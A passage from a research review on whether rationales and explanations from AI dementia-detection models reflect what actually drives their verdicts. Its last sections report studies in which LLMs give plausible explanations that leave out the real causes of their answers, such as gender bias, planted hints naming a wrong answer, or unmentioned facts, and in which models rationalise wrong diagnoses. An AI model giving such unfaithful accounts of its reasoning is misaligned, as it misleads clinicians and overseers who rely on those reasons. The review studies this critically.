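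Without the analysis, the system gave ten fewer correct verdicts, a much larger effect than in Bang and colleagues' experiment. The drop is statistically significant at the 5% level unless the analysis also turned six or more correct verdicts into wrong ones, which can't be determined from the published figures. The complete system gave similar results in three runs, so its score of 65 was not due to luck, but each reduced version ran only once.

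Keyword relevance mattered most. Without it, the detector missed 13 patients instead of five and classified only one more person correctly than it did with no analysis at all. This fits Li and colleagues' good results from simply counting keywords.

The other single-feature results are harder to interpret. Removing the features one at a time reduced the number of correct verdicts by four, two, five and nine. These losses add up to 20, twice the loss from removing the entire analysis. If the features merely overlapped, the sum would be smaller than that loss. The larger sum could mean that the features help mainly in combination, or it could be noise, since retraining a network on 166 speakers may change several verdicts by chance.

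Decisions unrelated to the analysis had effects of a similar size. Hsu and colleagues tried removing the examiner's words from the transcripts with an LLM and with software that separates voices. F1 was 0.92 with the LLM and 0.82 with the software. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but the final system uses the LLM and also scores 0.92. The match also suggests that the researchers compared the methods on the test speakers, which would make the final result somewhat inflated.

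### Why the analysis does so poorly alone

The network classified 41 of 71 people correctly (57.75%) when the analysis was its only input. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 69%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Labeling everyone healthy would have been correct for 36 people.

That is surprising, because the analysis contains scores that separate the groups well. On each of the four scores, the average patient and the average healthy speaker differ by about 1.15 standard deviations, a quantity known as Cohen's d. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the groups are the same size, a cut-off halfway between the two averages has an accuracy of

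Φ(d ÷ 2) = Φ(0.575) ≈ 0.72

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One score and one cut-off should therefore classify about 51 of the 71 people correctly, ten more than the network did with all four scores and the accompanying text.

The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on assuming bell curves. Based on the published quartiles for richness of detail, about three-quarters of patients score 4 or below and at least half of healthy speakers score 5 or above. A cut-off between 4 and 5 would then correctly classify at least 63% of people, whatever the shape of the distributions.

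So the network seems to make poor use of the numbers that a clinician would probably look at first. One likely reason is that two analyses with the same four headings and much the same vocabulary may get similar embeddings even if the fluency score is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The network's first layer also has 786,432 weights to learn from only 166 speakers, although the transcript-only version had the same problem and got 55 right. Bang and colleagues' network processed each opinion token by token, without first compressing it into a single embedding, and got 50 right, close to the 51 expected from one good score.

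The comparison has weaknesses. The group differences come from all 237 speakers in ADReSSo, most of whom were in the training set, while the 57.75% comes from the 71 test speakers. Hsu and colleagues took the scores from one randomly selected run and the ablations from one fixed run, and they don't say whether these were the same run. Still, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because a method with a true accuracy of 72% would get 41 or fewer of 71 people right less than 1% of the time.

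Hsu and colleagues' analysis therefore meets one of the two conditions for being the basis of the verdict. Removing it worsens the detector's performance, but the analysis alone is far from sufficient. A clinician who reads "richness of detail: 3 out of 7" and takes that number as the reason for the verdict may well be mistaken. The analysis seems to change some verdicts, but the network could be responding to its wording, or to some combination of wording and transcript that no reader would notice. Training a simple classifier on just the four numbers would be an easy way to learn more, but Hsu and colleagues don't report one.

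Another experiment could replace GPT-4's analysis with a neutral retelling, such as the LLM-written summaries in *Beyond surface form*, which contain no assessment of the speaker. If adding a summary to the transcript helped as much as adding the analysis, the clinical assessment probably wasn't responsible for the improvement.

### Hidden states with and without a rationale

The rationale is harder to isolate in DeTAiL, Wang and colleagues' detector, because its classifier receives a single average of hidden states that doesn't keep the rationale separate. Wang and colleagues compared DeTAiL with a classifier that received hidden states from the original LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts both audio and text but wrote no rationale in this version.

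The experiments used ADReSS and a second dataset, the Longitudinal Early-Onset Alzheimer's Disease Study (LEADS). LEADS includes more than 300 people with an average age of 57, and biomarkers support their diagnoses. Some participants have Alzheimer's disease, some have other cognitive impairments and some are healthy. The table lists the AUC for each method.

| Method | ADReSS: patients or healthy | LEADS: impaired or healthy | LEADS: Alzheimer's or other impairment |
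|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the original LLM, no rationale | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.839 |
| DeTAiL with its own rationale | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| DeTAiL with a rationale from Gemini | 0.924 | 0.919 | 0.844 |
| The retrained LLM's written answer | 0.905 | 0.862 | 0.609 |
| BERT and Whisper embeddings, no rationale | 0.941 | 0.963 | 0.891 |

Adding a rationale raised the AUC on ADReSS from 0.889 to 0.936 but lowered it on LEADS from 0.944 to 0.913. Neither change is strong evidence that the rationale helps or hurts. On ADReSS, with 24 patients and 24 healthy speakers, an AUC of 0.889 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the number of correct verdicts rose only from 42 to 43. On LEADS, the researchers divided the data into ten parts, and the results varied by about 0.06 across them.

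The comparison also changes more than the rationale. DeTAiL uses an LLM trained on another model's rationales and then with reinforcement learning, while the baseline uses the LLM as released. A cleaner experiment would retrain the classifier using DeTAiL's LLM without the rationale. Wang and colleagues don't report that experiment.

They do compare reinforcement learning with and without prior training on rationales. That training raised the AUC of the LLM's written answers from 0.863 to 0.905 on ADReSS and from 0.817 to 0.862 on LEADS. But it also showed the LLM the correct diagnoses 20 times, so the rationales may not have helped.

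On LEADS, the written answers were much less accurate than a classifier applied to the original LLM's hidden states, so the LLM evidently contains diagnostic information that is missing from its written answers. BERT and Whisper embeddings without rationales had a higher AUC than DeTAiL in all three columns. Rationales may still help when the dataset changes, since DeTAiL was more robust to such a change than the simpler hidden-state classifier.

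The sound of the recordings may explain part of the difference between the datasets. With audio alone, the AUC was 0.628 on ADReSS and 0.663 on LEADS. With text alone, it was 0.847 and 0.873, and with both, it was 0.889 and 0.944. For privacy reasons, the model that wrote the LEADS training rationales received transcripts but no audio. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason the rationales didn't help on LEADS.

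### Rationales written with the diagnosis in hand

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote DeTAiL's label-conditioned training rationales from prompts that contained the correct diagnosis. Wang and colleagues told the model, "Your task is not to classify from scratch," and listed evidence to look for, such as vague references, repetitions and missing parts of the story. They told it not to invent symptoms or name the diagnosis, and to end each rationale with a sentence on why the observations are consistent with the diagnosis.

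As a sanity check, Wang and colleagues trained DeTAiL using these rationales. It separated impaired from healthy speakers perfectly (AUC 1.00), apparently on LEADS. They conclude that the rationales are largely consistent with the diagnoses. But one would also expect a perfect result if the rationales revealed the diagnoses.

A rationale can reveal the diagnosis without naming it. Two invented examples are "The speaker identifies the main characters and relates the events in order, with no clear word-finding difficulty," and "The speaker uses vague references and gives an incomplete account." Anyone could guess which one Gemini would write for a healthy person, and a classifier could do the same without access to the recordings.

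*RORA* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate rationales, describes label leakage, in which a rationale restates or paraphrases the answer and an evaluation model uses this as a shortcut. Removing the obvious words may not prevent leakage. In *READER* (2026), a detector of AI-written text produces a rationale for each verdict, and a separate classifier could still predict the verdict from the rationale after the researchers masked the words "AI" and "human".

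Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with leakage. None of their detectors that worked without the diagnosis scored above 0.966 at separating impaired from healthy speakers in LEADS. The sanity check reached only 0.93 at separating Alzheimer's disease from other impairments, about the same as the best detector without rationales (0.938). A rationale for either kind of impairment would list deficits, so its general tone would be a much weaker clue to which diagnosis Gemini had received.

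When DeTAiL used Gemini's rationales in the main experiments, its AUC was 0.924 on ADReSS and 0.919 on LEADS, compared with 1.00 in the sanity check. If the rationales in the main experiments also came from a model that knew the diagnosis, they should have leaked it too. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Gemini wrote the test speakers' rationales without the diagnosis in the main experiments and with it in the sanity check. In that case, the gap between 0.919 and 1.00 would roughly measure how much the diagnosis added to the text.

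Experiments in other fields give more direct evidence that giving a model the answer shapes its reasoning. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a different one. A model that works out its own answer should mostly ignore the replacement, but this model reproduced it 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points more than chance. According to the paper, a model trained on such reasoning can pick up the habit of justifying a fixed answer, even though it is never given an answer in use. The risk is greatest when the answer is short and comes without reasoning, as with a diagnosis.

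Labels can also change an LLM's explanation substantially without changing its verdict, as *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found by having LLMs judge material with and without seeing labels. Mistral-7B often used language that supported the label, while Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B rarely did. Gemini could therefore be more or less prone to slanting its text towards the label than these models, and only a test on dementia recordings would show which.

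There is some evidence in favour of label-conditioned rationales. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that they were similar in meaning to rationales written without the answer when the model would have answered correctly anyway. The paper acknowledges that this similarity doesn't rule out after-the-fact justification. In dementia detection, the finding would also leave out the many recordings that a model misclassifies without the diagnosis. Cui and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write label-conditioned explanations, but without the diagnosis it was right about only 64% of their English speakers. On one of their Chinese datasets, which had three categories, it was right 39% of the time.

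A rationale's success at predicting the diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that its clinical observations are good. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) found that rationales predicted the correct answer better when the model wrote them from the input and its own predicted answer than when it wrote them from the input alone. To find out whether Gemini's rationales have the same problem, researchers could give Gemini the wrong diagnosis for some speakers and ask clinicians which rationales the recordings support.

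### Which kinds of evidence went with correct verdicts

Wang and colleagues also searched DeTAiL's ADReSS rationales for keywords belonging to different types of evidence, then calculated how often the verdict was correct when a rationale mentioned each type. Among the common types, verdicts were most often correct when the rationale mentioned repeated words or self-corrections, and least often correct when it mentioned narrative coherence.

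This agrees with the earlier evidence that repetitions and self-corrections are markers of the disease. It also makes sense for a language model, because a repeated word is visible in the transcript, while coherence requires a judgement about the whole answer. Healthy people may also jump from one detail to another when describing a busy picture.

The method can't show that repetition caused any of the verdicts. A keyword search may count "no repetition" as a mention of repetition, and people who repeat themselves a lot may be easier to classify for other reasons. The test set has only 48 speakers, so some types of evidence probably appeared in few rationales. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the rationales as faithful clinical explanations without further validation.

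### One speech model that classifies and explains

Cui and colleagues tested whether learning to explain makes a model better at classifying. They trained one version of the speech model Kimi-Audio only to classify, one only to write explanations, and one to do both. The explanation-only version doesn't output a class, so GPT-4o-mini inferred the diagnosis from its explanations.

The English data combined ADReSS and ADReSSo. The Chinese data came from two datasets, NCMMSC-AD and PUTH-AD. NCMMSC-AD is a research challenge dataset with recordings of 175 people and a mixture of speaking tasks. For PUTH-AD, the researchers recorded 166 people in Beijing doing four tasks each. Both Chinese datasets have three categories (healthy, MCI and dementia), so guessing would be right about a third of the time. In PUTH-AD, the categories come from scores on two screening tests rather than a doctor's diagnosis.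 The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Data and task | Classification only | Classification and explanation | Diagnosis inferred from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Cookie Theft | 0.754 | 0.893 | 0.480 |
| NCMMSC-AD, mixed tasks | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.501 |
| PUTH-AD, naming animals | 0.530 | 0.553 | 0.442 |
| PUTH-AD, picture of a family party | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.465 |
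| PUTH-AD, Cookie Theft | 0.507 | 0.553 | 0.576 |
| PUTH-AD, talking about oneself | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Average | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.500 |

Training the model to explain as well as classify raised average accuracy from 0.622 to 0.666. Just over half of that gain came from the English data, where the combined version classified about ten more of the 71 test speakers correctly. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the classification-only version did unusually poorly on the English data. An LLM that Cui and colleagues trained on transcripts alone reached 0.802 there.

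The benefit was smaller with a second speech model, SALMONN. Its accuracy on the English data rose from 0.815 to 0.882, but its average over all six tasks barely changed, from 0.600 to 0.602, and the model did slightly worse on all four PUTH-AD tasks. SALMONN was built for English, which may be part of the reason.

Cui and colleagues suggest that writing explanations encourages the model to attend to relevant features of speech. Alternatively, the explanations may have taught it the diagnosis a second time. Gemini wrote them from prompts that gave the correct category and asked it to explain "why this person is classified as" healthy, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. The English explanations average 128 words, and much of each one points towards the diagnosis.

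Two further versions, neither of which Cui and colleagues report, could help to separate these possibilities. In one, the model would learn to write the transcript, which requires close attention to the speech but no clinical assessment. In the other, it would learn to write the explanation written for a different speaker with the same diagnosis. If the second version did as well as the original, the details about the individual speaker would not have mattered.

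Accuracy is poor when only the explanations are used, averaging 50.0%. On the English data, Kimi-Audio's explanations led to the right diagnosis 48% of the time, slightly below chance, while SALMONN's explanations of the same recordings did so 75.5% of the time.

Yet Kimi-Audio's English explanations were closer to Gemini's. They scored higher on BERT-Score, a measure of similarity in meaning (0.778 against 0.756), and contained more of the clinical keywords (67% against 58%). An explanation can evidently resemble the reference text and still support the wrong diagnosis, since "clear word-finding difficulty" and "no clear word-finding difficulty" differ by only one word.

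These figures don't describe the explanations a clinician would receive, because the explanation-only version is a separate model. The researchers selected it for how closely it reproduced Gemini's text, and the other two for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini may also have misread some explanations. A more relevant test would have GPT-4o-mini infer a diagnosis from the combined model's explanation and count how often the inferred diagnosis matched the combined model's own. The paper doesn't include that rate, although neurologists rated the combined model's explanations highly.

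Cui and colleagues publish examples in which the combined model's explanation supports a wrong classification. One patient described the Cookie Theft picture as a mother cooking while a grandmother handed a pot to her son. The model classified the patient as healthy, and its explanation cited these mistaken descriptions as evidence that the patient could identify the main people and actions.

In the other example, a healthy retired person talked about walks in the park and playing the stock market, and ended with "that's it." The model classified the person as having MCI and cited the informal phrasing as a sign of impairment. In both examples, the model justified its verdict even though the speech gave little support for it. A model trained only to justify a given diagnosis has not been trained to recognise when the evidence is weak.

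### Prompts that ask for reasoning

A simpler experiment is to ask an LLM for reasons and see whether its verdicts improve. *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT versus Bard in Detecting Alzheimer's Dementia* (Balamurali and Chen, 2024) did this with the 71 ADReSSo test speakers and three chatbots from 2023. One prompt asked only whether the speaker was healthy or had Alzheimer's dementia. Another also asked for comments on syntax, vocabulary, coherence and other features. With the longer prompt, the number of correct verdicts rose from 33 to 41 for GPT-3.5 and from 25 to 29 for GPT-4, but fell from 41 to 35 for Google's Bard. GPT-4's totals were low partly because it often answered that it was unsure.

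Later researchers often call such methods "chain-of-thought", a term for prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, but the name can mislead. In *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a prompt that lists four steps, such as checking whether the speaker mentions key objects and notices the hazards. They also calculate the proportion of 12 cue words, including "stool", "sink" and "cookie", that each person used. However, their LLM never writes out any steps. A linear classifier predicts whether the person has Alzheimer's directly from the LLM's internal numbers, so there is no rationale for a clinician to read.

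Park and colleagues' prompt improved accuracy on the 48 ADReSS test speakers, from 36 correct verdicts to 40 with automatic transcripts and from 40 to 42 with manual ones. The paper's headline improvement of 16.7% seems to compare the best result on manual transcripts with the weakest on automatic ones. The count of cue words could account for the gains within each transcript type, as keyword relevance did for most of the benefit in Hsu and colleagues' system. Park and colleagues don't test the count and the reasoning steps separately.

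*Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Zolnoori, 2026) tested written rationales more directly. The prompts for three small LLMs contained example transcripts with their diagnoses, and some versions of the prompts added a rationale to each example. On the 50 speakers used to choose the settings, rationales from a much larger model raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.78 for the smallest LLM and from 0.61 to 0.77 for Ministral 8B.

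That improvement disappeared on the 71 test speakers. With rationales, both models reached an F1 of at most 0.72, and the smallest model, LLaMA 3B, reached that only by majority vote over five runs. With example transcripts and no rationales, both reached 0.73. Only LLaMA 8B did better with rationales. LLaMA 3B did best when trained to output only the diagnosis, and its F1 of 0.83 was the highest in the comparison.

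## Tests that alter the input or the model to find what drives the verdict

Suppose a detector labels a speaker as having dementia, and the explanation gives vague pronouns as the reason. If the explanation is right, changing each "she" to "the mother" or "the girl" should lower the detector's probability of dementia. If the probability doesn't change, the pronouns probably didn't cause the verdict, even if they were vague. The explanation is a claim about what caused the verdict, so listening to the recording can't settle whether it is right.

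An intervention keeps the trained detector, unlike most ablations of whole descriptions, and changes something in its input or switches off part of its network for the same speaker.

### Masking and restoring highlighted words

Word highlights, like the heat maps that Karlekar and colleagues made, are the easiest explanations to test. An attribution method ranks the words in a transcript by how strongly each one supposedly pushed the verdict towards dementia. A deletion test masks the top-ranked words and measures how far the probability of dementia falls. An insertion test starts from a masked transcript, restores the top-ranked words and measures how far the probability rises. If p is the probability of dementia and S is the set of top-ranked words, then

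deletion effect = p(transcript) − p(transcript with S masked)

insertion effect = p(masked transcript with S restored) − p(masked transcript)

Both effects should be positive if the highlighted words really support the verdict.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ran both tests on a detector that diagnoses by filling in a blank. It adds "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank to the end of each transcript, and BERT predicts the missing word. "Healthy" counts as one verdict, while "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count as the other. The researchers trained the detector on 105 transcripts of health interviews and the 108 ADReSS training transcripts, then tested it on the 48 ADReSS test transcripts. Accuracy averaged 83% over five random seeds, compared with 81% for an ordinary BERT classifier that received only the transcript.

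They ranked the words with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the real transcript and tracks how the prediction changes. The words that moved the prediction most towards dementia included "reach", "out", "something", "cookies" and "well", while "okay", "lid", "guess", "curtains" and a transcription code were among those that moved it most towards health. Anyone describing the Cookie Theft picture might use most of these words. Even "uh", which clinicians associate with impairment, counted slightly towards health on average. In the invented answer quoted earlier, the opening "Okay" would probably have moved the prediction towards health more than any other word.

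The rankings were also unstable. The average attribution for "cookies" was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five seeds, so the same word could push the verdict in either direction depending on the seed. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a version of SHAP, the two methods agreed on the direction of effect for only 11 of the 20 most prominent words.

The table shows how much the deletion and insertion tests changed the predicted probability of dementia. The third detector received the same added sentence as the first but classified the text in the ordinary way.

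| Detector | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in a blank | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Fills in a blank | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary classifier | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary classifier with the added sentence | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Ordinary classifier with the added sentence | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

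Restoring the words highlighted as evidence of dementia lowered the blank-filling detector's probability of dementia, and restoring more of them lowered it further, so the highlights were misleading. Restoring words had the expected effect on both ordinary classifiers. The added sentence alone can't explain the difference, since one of those classifiers received it too. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that predicting a word at the blank mixes information from the transcript, the added sentence and the possible answers in a way that ranking single words can't capture.

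Even the ordinary classifier didn't do well on every test. Masking the half of a transcript's words that most favoured dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than one percentage point. However, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that the effects of masking 50% of the words may partly reflect how different such transcripts are from BERT's training data. Replacing words with natural alternatives, as in the pronoun example, avoids this problem but takes more work.

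This experiment tested highlighted words, not written descriptions of patients. It still matters for descriptions that an LLM writes from attributions, because any errors in the attributions would carry over.

### Prose written from attributions

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies that arrangement in a system that uses no speech. The system predicts whether someone with MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, from data such as brain scans, spinal fluid, genotype and cognitive tests. An LLM then receives each input's share of the prediction, calculated the same way as SHAP values, and writes a report for the clinician.

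Kamalov took 307 people with complete data, hid the results of every possible combination of four costly kinds of test, and had four LLMs write a total of 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. He could then check a report's claims by restoring the hidden results. For example, if a report stated that a spinal fluid test would alter the prediction, he could restore the spinal fluid results and see whether the prediction changed.

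Under ordinary prompting, the LLMs' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right only 27% to 41% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. An LLM that recommends every missing test would score this badly if most tests change the prediction little. Checking each statement against the prediction model raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight LLMs and 99.9% for the proprietary one.

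The LLMs were much better at repeating the information they had been given. Between 86% and 88% of the open-weight models' statements about the available tests matched the attributions. But when a test was missing, the system had to substitute a value, such as an average, and 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests the patient had supposedly never taken. The more attribution these tests received, the more often the reports cited them as evidence.

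This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing written explanations of a dementia prediction by intervention. The same approach could work for speech. For example, if the verdict depends, according to a written explanation, on the speaker not having mentioned the overflowing sink, a researcher could add a sentence about the sink to the transcript and run the detector again.

### What a model contains and what it uses

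Researchers can also look for diagnostic information inside a detector by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the diagnosis, from a network's hidden states. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* describes a probe on a small Llama model that the researchers had retrained to detect the disease. They trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of each transcript, then applied it to every word to see where retraining had changed its output.

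Some words changed noticeably, as did the transcribers' markers for pauses, repetitions and unintelligible speech. The paper concludes that these elements "play a central role" in the detector's improved performance. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't alter the markers to see whether the verdict changed. The probe was also fitted to the retrained model's hidden states, so part of the difference may come from applying it to the earlier model.

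The researchers stripped the markers from the held-out transcripts and trained a second model to put plausible ones back. The detector classified 84% of the resulting transcripts correctly, about the same as with the originals (85%). Labeling everyone a patient would have been correct 77% of the time. Running the detector on the stripped transcripts as well would directly test how much it depends on the markers.

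A probe can recover the diagnosis from a detector's hidden states even when the explanation of the detector's verdict is misleading. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's blank-filling detector had the misleading word highlights, but a probe of its hidden state at the blank predicted the diagnosis with a macro-F1 of 0.80, the best result of any position probed.

### Silencing neurons in speech models

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) intervened on the models themselves. They studied eight open models that accept speech, including Kimi-Audio, which Cui and colleagues later trained to write explanations in their detector. Each model received a Cookie Theft recording, a transcript or both, and chose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired". The researchers ran every item with the options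 in both orders and averaged the results, so that a bias toward answer A or B would largely cancel out.

A neuron in such a model is a unit that outputs one number at each position in the input. For each model and type of input, the researchers took 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and confidently. They measured how often each neuron was active for each group, then picked the 0.5% of neurons whose activity was most clearly higher for healthy speakers and the 0.5% whose activity was most clearly higher for impaired speakers. They then silenced one of these two sets at a time by setting its outputs to zero, and ran the model on other speakers. For comparison, they silenced 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

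Five of the eight models performed reliably enough to analyse. In three of them, silencing a chosen set of neurons shifted verdicts far more than silencing random sets did. The largest effect was in Kimi-Audio, when it received speech and a transcript with pauses and hesitations written out. Silencing the neurons that were more active for healthy speakers turned 88% of its correct "healthy" verdicts into "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets. Only 7 of the 24 chosen sets passed the researchers' statistical test.

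The silenced neurons seem to matter specifically for judgments about cognition. Silencing any of the four sets with the strongest effects didn't change the models' answers about a speaker's gender. The neurons weren't tied to sound either, since silencing sets chosen using speech alone also shifted verdicts on transcripts.

Yet the models could still rank speakers by impairment almost as well as before. The table covers the four strongest sets. The rank correlation compares the speakers' order before and after silencing, and 1 means no change.

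| Model and input | Group for which the neurons were more active | Change in AUC | Rank correlation | Share of the change explained by one constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | −0.059 | 0.93 | 91% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | Impaired | −0.040 | 0.95 | 89% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | Impaired | 0.001 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Healthy | 0.000 | 0.94 | 61% |

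The last column shows how well the researchers could reproduce the effect by adding the same number to every speaker's log-odds, the total that the logistic formula converts into a probability. In the invented three-score detector described earlier, this is like changing the intercept. Raising it from −2.5 to −0.5 adds 2 to everyone's total, within the range of average shifts these four sets caused (1.6 to 2.6). A healthy speaker whose total was −1 goes from a probability of 0.27 to 0.73 and becomes a false alarm. The patient whose total was 0.7 goes from 0.67 to 0.94 and still ranks above the healthy speaker.

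A complete explanation of that false alarm would have to describe the model as well as the healthy speaker. Their speech is the same as before, and a description of it might correctly list a vague word and a long pause. Those details help to explain why this speaker's total is higher than someone else's, but not why a total that used to count as "healthy" now counts as "impaired". That depends on how strongly the model leans towards one answer for everybody.

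Silencing neurons is artificial, so it doesn't show that an unaltered model is biased towards either answer. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the unaltered models differed widely in which answer they favoured, and that adding audio to a transcript could shift a model towards either one. Developers can correct an overall bias by choosing a suitable cut-off, if they have enough labelled speakers to find one.

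The study also shows why probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, are poor evidence of cause. A probe trained on the selected neurons identified impaired speakers with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, much better than the models' own answers (0.67 to 0.84). But probes trained on random neurons did almost as well, and so did a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the transcript (0.91). Diagnostic information is spread throughout the network, even though control over the answer can be concentrated in a small part of it.

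Zhao and colleagues read each verdict from the probabilities of the two option letters and didn't test any written explanations. A next step would be to silence the same neurons in a model that also writes reasons. If the verdict flipped and the model then described deficits in speech it had just called normal, its reasons would depend on the verdict.

### Written reasons in medical exam questions

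Most direct tests of written reasons come from outside dementia research. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that LLMs could give explanations that concealed the influence of biases, including social stereotypes. Matton, Ness and colleagues give a similar example in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman had the age and skills previously given to the man, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never mentioned gender.

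Matton and colleagues then tested three LLMs on 30 medical exam questions, each about an imaginary patient. They had GPT-4o list the facts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrite the question with one fact missing. They measured a fact's effect by comparing the model's answers with and without it:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) ÷ P(y))

P(y) is how often the model chooses answer y to the original question, P′(y) is how often it does so after the fact is removed, and the sum covers all possible answers. The result is zero if nothing changes. If there are two answers and the more common one falls from 90% to 60%, the result is about 0.31. The researchers also measured how often the model's explanations named each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the facts' effects, and it would be 1 if the model always cited facts in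 proportion to their influence.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is large (for Claude, the 90% interval is 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking is unreliable. In one question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and further fluids in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any fact on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always gave reasons a doctor would find sensible, namely her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10).

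*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) used newer models and a simpler method, adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). The 2024 paper had found that faithfulness varied by model, task and type of explanation. In the 2026 study, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 medical exam questions, supporting each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

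That figure is compatible with the models having used the reasoning they gave. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer, so a good doctor who based a diagnosis on five findings might well keep it if one were removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. They put more weight on the result that blanking out evidence corrected wrong answers more readily than it made right ones wrong. But the models got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT, which had the fewest errors.

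Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 13% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. Changes were less common when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which Bolla and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models took shortcuts and then rationalised their answers. A more mundane explanation is that models tend to be more confident in correct answers, which makes those answers harder to change. One of the models also gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, so some of its changes may have been unrelated to the missing concept.

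The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is stronger evidence that a model's explanation can leave out what caused its answer, because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

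When a model follows an explicit hint, it is partly just following instructions. The same models didn't start favouring B when given a subtler cue, a prompt in which B was the correct answer to every worked example. But a dementia detector's prompt could easily contain something like a hint, such as a referral letter that mentions suspected Alzheimer's disease or the examiner's repeated encouragement to say more. An LLM could base its verdict on those words and then attribute it to the patient's use of pronouns.

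All these experiments changed the question and let the model write new reasons, so they test whether the cited evidence affects the answer but not whether the written reasoning does. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) nevertheless describes the study by Afolabi and colleagues as if it had removed steps from the reasoning itself. That review also points out that the study covers only multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a free description of someone's speech.

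### A rationale as extra input

Some researchers think tests like these hold rationales to the wrong standard. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal to treat a rationale as an addition to the prompt, without expecting it to record how the model reached its answer. A rationale can be useful in that role even if it describes the computation poorly. For example, if the model writes "the speaker never mentions the sink", it can use that observation in later steps, which may improve the answer.

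Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such a benefit. When they trained on LEADS and tested on ADReSS, the AUC was 0.823 for DeTAiL, which uses rationales, and 0.782 for a classifier applied to the original LLM's hidden states. When they trained on ADReSS and tested on LEADS, the AUCs were 0.853 and 0.775. The results varied considerably between runs, and DeTAiL's LLM had also had extra training, so the rationales may not account for all of the difference.

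This is a good argument for letting a detector write rationales, but a weak one for showing them to a clinician as the reason for the verdict. A doctor who reads "because the speaker repeats the main event" will reasonably assume that the verdict would have been less likely without the repetition. Developers who regard the rationale only as extra input should label it that way.

The argument also makes a prediction. If the rationale works as an addition to the prompt, then changing it should sometimes change the answer.

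### Swapping the description while the speech stays fixed

The most direct test of a description is to give the detector one speaker's speech together with another speaker's description. Suppose that a detector has correctly classified a patient and a healthy speaker. Their speech and descriptions can be combined in four ways:

| Speech from | Description of | Verdict if only the speech matters | Verdict if only the description matters |
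|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | Dementia | Dementia |
| Healthy speaker | Healthy speaker | Healthy | Healthy |
| Patient | Healthy speaker | Dementia | Healthy |
| Healthy speaker | Patient | Healthy | Dementia |

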